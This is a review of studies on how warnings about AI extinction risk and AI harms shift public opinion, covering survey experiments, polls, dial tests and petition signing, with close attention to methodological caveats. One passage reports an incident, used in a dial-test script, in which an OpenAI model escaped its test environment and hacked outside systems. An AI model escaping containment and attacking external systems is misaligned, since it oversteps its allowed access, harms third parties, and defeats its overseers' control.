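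In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, reading about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In their third, it raised them by 0.25. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, whereas they should have fallen if the warnings were a distraction. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so chance alone could have made three or four look significant at the usual 5 percent level.

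Warnings about extinction therefore don't seem to make people care less about present harms. The warnings could still take up space in newspapers or time in legislatures, but these experiments did not measure that.

In the third experiment, people thought a catastrophe much less likely than present harms, but they rated the impact of the two, if they happened, about the same. Taken literally, these ratings imply that a catastrophe for humanity would be about as bad as biased software. People may have rated the impact of a catastrophe lower because they thought it unlikely, or they may have rated present harms so high that the scale left little room for a higher rating. Either way, it is hard to say how much fear a quarter of a point represents.

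Longer warnings can also change people's views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, participants thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio called the Bayes factor. For safety testing, the Bayes factor was 37. The evidence on whether people became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

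If warnings reduce faith in safety testing, they could make people doubt one of the main remedies that experts propose. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and gave everyone the two sets in the same order. If the second set drew more doubtful answers, faith in testing would have seemed to fall even if the articles had no effect. Another 718 participants answered the same questions but read neutral descriptions of AI, so comparing the two groups would solve the problem. The result about society is more secure because that question was the same both times.

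### Adding counterarguments

Someone usually replies to a public warning, as happened with Dario Amodei's. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, found by accident how much a reply might matter. In the small polls described in its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Each then read one of eleven arguments and gave a second estimate.

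The first poll listed counterarguments under the arguments. After seeing both, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, although many of those who lowered it called the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. The gap between 20 and 15 percent could be due to chance, which would produce one that large about one time in 15.

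The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave lower initial estimates. AI Impacts suggests that buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. If the ranges on the buttons can change estimates this much, many people probably had no firm estimate before the poll.

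A much larger experiment suggests that a warning can still affect people who also hear the opposing case. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned some respondents to read a statement by an imaginary politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. The politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions in one version, promised new jobs and higher productivity in another, and presented both possibilities in a third.

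Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The warning raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, more than half the effect of the warning. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because the politician in the balanced statement promised to promote AI as well as protect workers, so some readers could have wanted intervention to speed AI up. The AI Impacts comparison is also less reliable, since it compares different polls instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments.

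### Who changes their mind

Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before-and-after answers of 89 people in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

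The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The table breaks down the changes by how much people said they had already heard about the subject, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate (%) | Lowered estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 |

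Newcomers may have changed their minds most because more of the arguments were new to them. All the groups began with similar estimates, so the difference wasn't simply due to the experts having less room to raise theirs. But people described their familiarity only afterwards, and those whom Soares had just persuaded might have concluded that they had known little before.

The experts' results are weak evidence that expertise protects people from persuasion. Even if each of the ten had been as likely to raise their estimate as the people who had heard "a great deal", there would have been about an 8 percent chance that none of them did. Their expertise was also self-reported.

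The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. No comparison group heard a different talk, so we can't rule out that some people raised their estimates because they felt the organisers expected it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some left early because they were unconvinced, the average change would look larger than it was.

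In the three-country experiment, the warning had more effect on people who had been optimistic about AI, and the optimistic statement had more effect on those who had been pessimistic. Battiston and colleagues conclude that such statements reduce polarisation. We would expect the opposite if people simply dismissed claims that didn't suit them. However, part of the pattern may arise because pessimists who already want the government to intervene can't be converted to that view.

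### Whether the messenger matters

Campaigners often try to persuade people that AI is dangerous by telling them that experts think so. In the AI Impacts polls, this argument was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the danger, behind even a control argument that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

The expert argument may have come last because participants deferred to experts, rather than because they refused to. According to a reader's comment under the post, the argument gave 5 percent as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction. Participants in the polls started with an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent, so most of them would have had to lower their estimates to agree with the experts. Someone who began at 24 percent and weighted the experts' figure equally with her own would end at 14.5 percent. A warning from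 experts can therefore reassure people who were more worried than the experts. But only about 45 people in the main poll read each argument, so the expert argument may also have come last by chance.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the effect of the source more directly. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts predicted that AI would help buildings use less energy, and two warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. One text of each kind cited a scientific source and the other a news article.

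Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved the average.

| | Scientific source | News source |
|---|---|---|
| AI will save energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI will use a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content mattered a great deal, but the source hardly mattered. Of the many outcomes measured, only people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge depended significantly on the source, and one such result could easily be due to chance.

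This is good evidence that a scientific label adds little to a claim that people would also accept from a newspaper. It doesn't show that people ignore who is speaking, because the two versions differed by a few words and a link, and neither source had an obvious interest in the answer. In Kahan's 2011 experiment, people's opinions of an author depended heavily on whether he agreed with them, but he had the same credentials in every version. Neither experiment compared a speaker who profits from AI with one who doesn't.

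In July and August 2026, Engagious, a commercial research firm, tested warnings from company heads on groups of conservatives and liberals. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found these warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

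Liberals may have accepted the warnings because they already agreed with them, or because they thought executives who admitted to a danger were speaking against their own interests. Conservatives may have disliked these particular men or suspected that the warnings would lead to more regulation. Trust in the companies is an unlikely explanation, because Pew had found that Democrats had less confidence in AI companies than Republicans did.

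For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People found this much more persuasive, and many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident, which may be why national polls changed so little after the year's incidents. But the firm also changed other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions. It wanted to find a convincing case for regulation, so it had less reason to check whether the incident alone made the difference.

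Researchers could test how much the speaker matters by randomly attributing the same warning, or the same reassurance, to a company head, an academic or a government official. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. This design has six groups, so at that size it would need about 2,400 people. Testing whether the speaker matters more for warnings than for reassurances would take about twice as many, because that comparison combines the sampling error of four groups instead of two.

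### Getting people to act

Even a convincing warning may not lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. They expected messages about extinction to work poorly, partly because people avoid thinking about death. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person picked the most and least compelling message in each of 15 sets of four.

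Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about extinction did worst overall, though they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had persuaded people to contact their representatives. The low ranking for extinction therefore doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines make people somewhat more worried about catastrophe.

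With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can sharply lower a theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because people disliked a message about an AI therapist. The most popular theme also may not be the best at mobilising people. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

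Battiston and colleagues measured action by offering people a choice of real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did. In the control group, about a quarter of the people willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12 percent of the actual signatures. The balanced petition received 52 percent and the pessimistic one 36 percent. A message that people call compelling in a survey might therefore do badly in a real campaign.

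### How long the effects last

In all of these studies, people gave their final answers soon after reading or hearing the message, when they could still remember it and many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. In the energy experiment, the warning lowered people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by about 29 points, but it raised their support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. Some of the 29-point drop may come from people repeating what they had just read. Brodeur and colleagues call for research on whether the effects last and how seeing such messages repeatedly changes them.

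People in the control groups have already heard warnings about AI from the news, films and friends, so the experiments measure the effect of one more warning. A small effect could mean that warnings don't work, or that earlier ones have already persuaded most of the people who were open to them. The large changes among newcomers at Harvard fit the second explanation, but that event had no control group.

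Outside an experiment, people choose what to read. Someone who trusts AI companies to test their own models might become worried if a researcher paid her to read three articles about catastrophe, but at home she would probably skip them. A real warning may therefore reach a smaller share of people than one in an experiment, though those it reaches may hear it many times.

To find out whether a warning's effect lasts, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks or months later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did repeat its interviews with the same people, but it didn't assign any warnings. If it had given half of its 1,241 participants a warning during the first interview, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would have been about 5 points. The Center could then have detected an effect as large as the 6.7 points in the three-country experiment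 if all of it had lasted until the second interview, but not if half of it had worn off.
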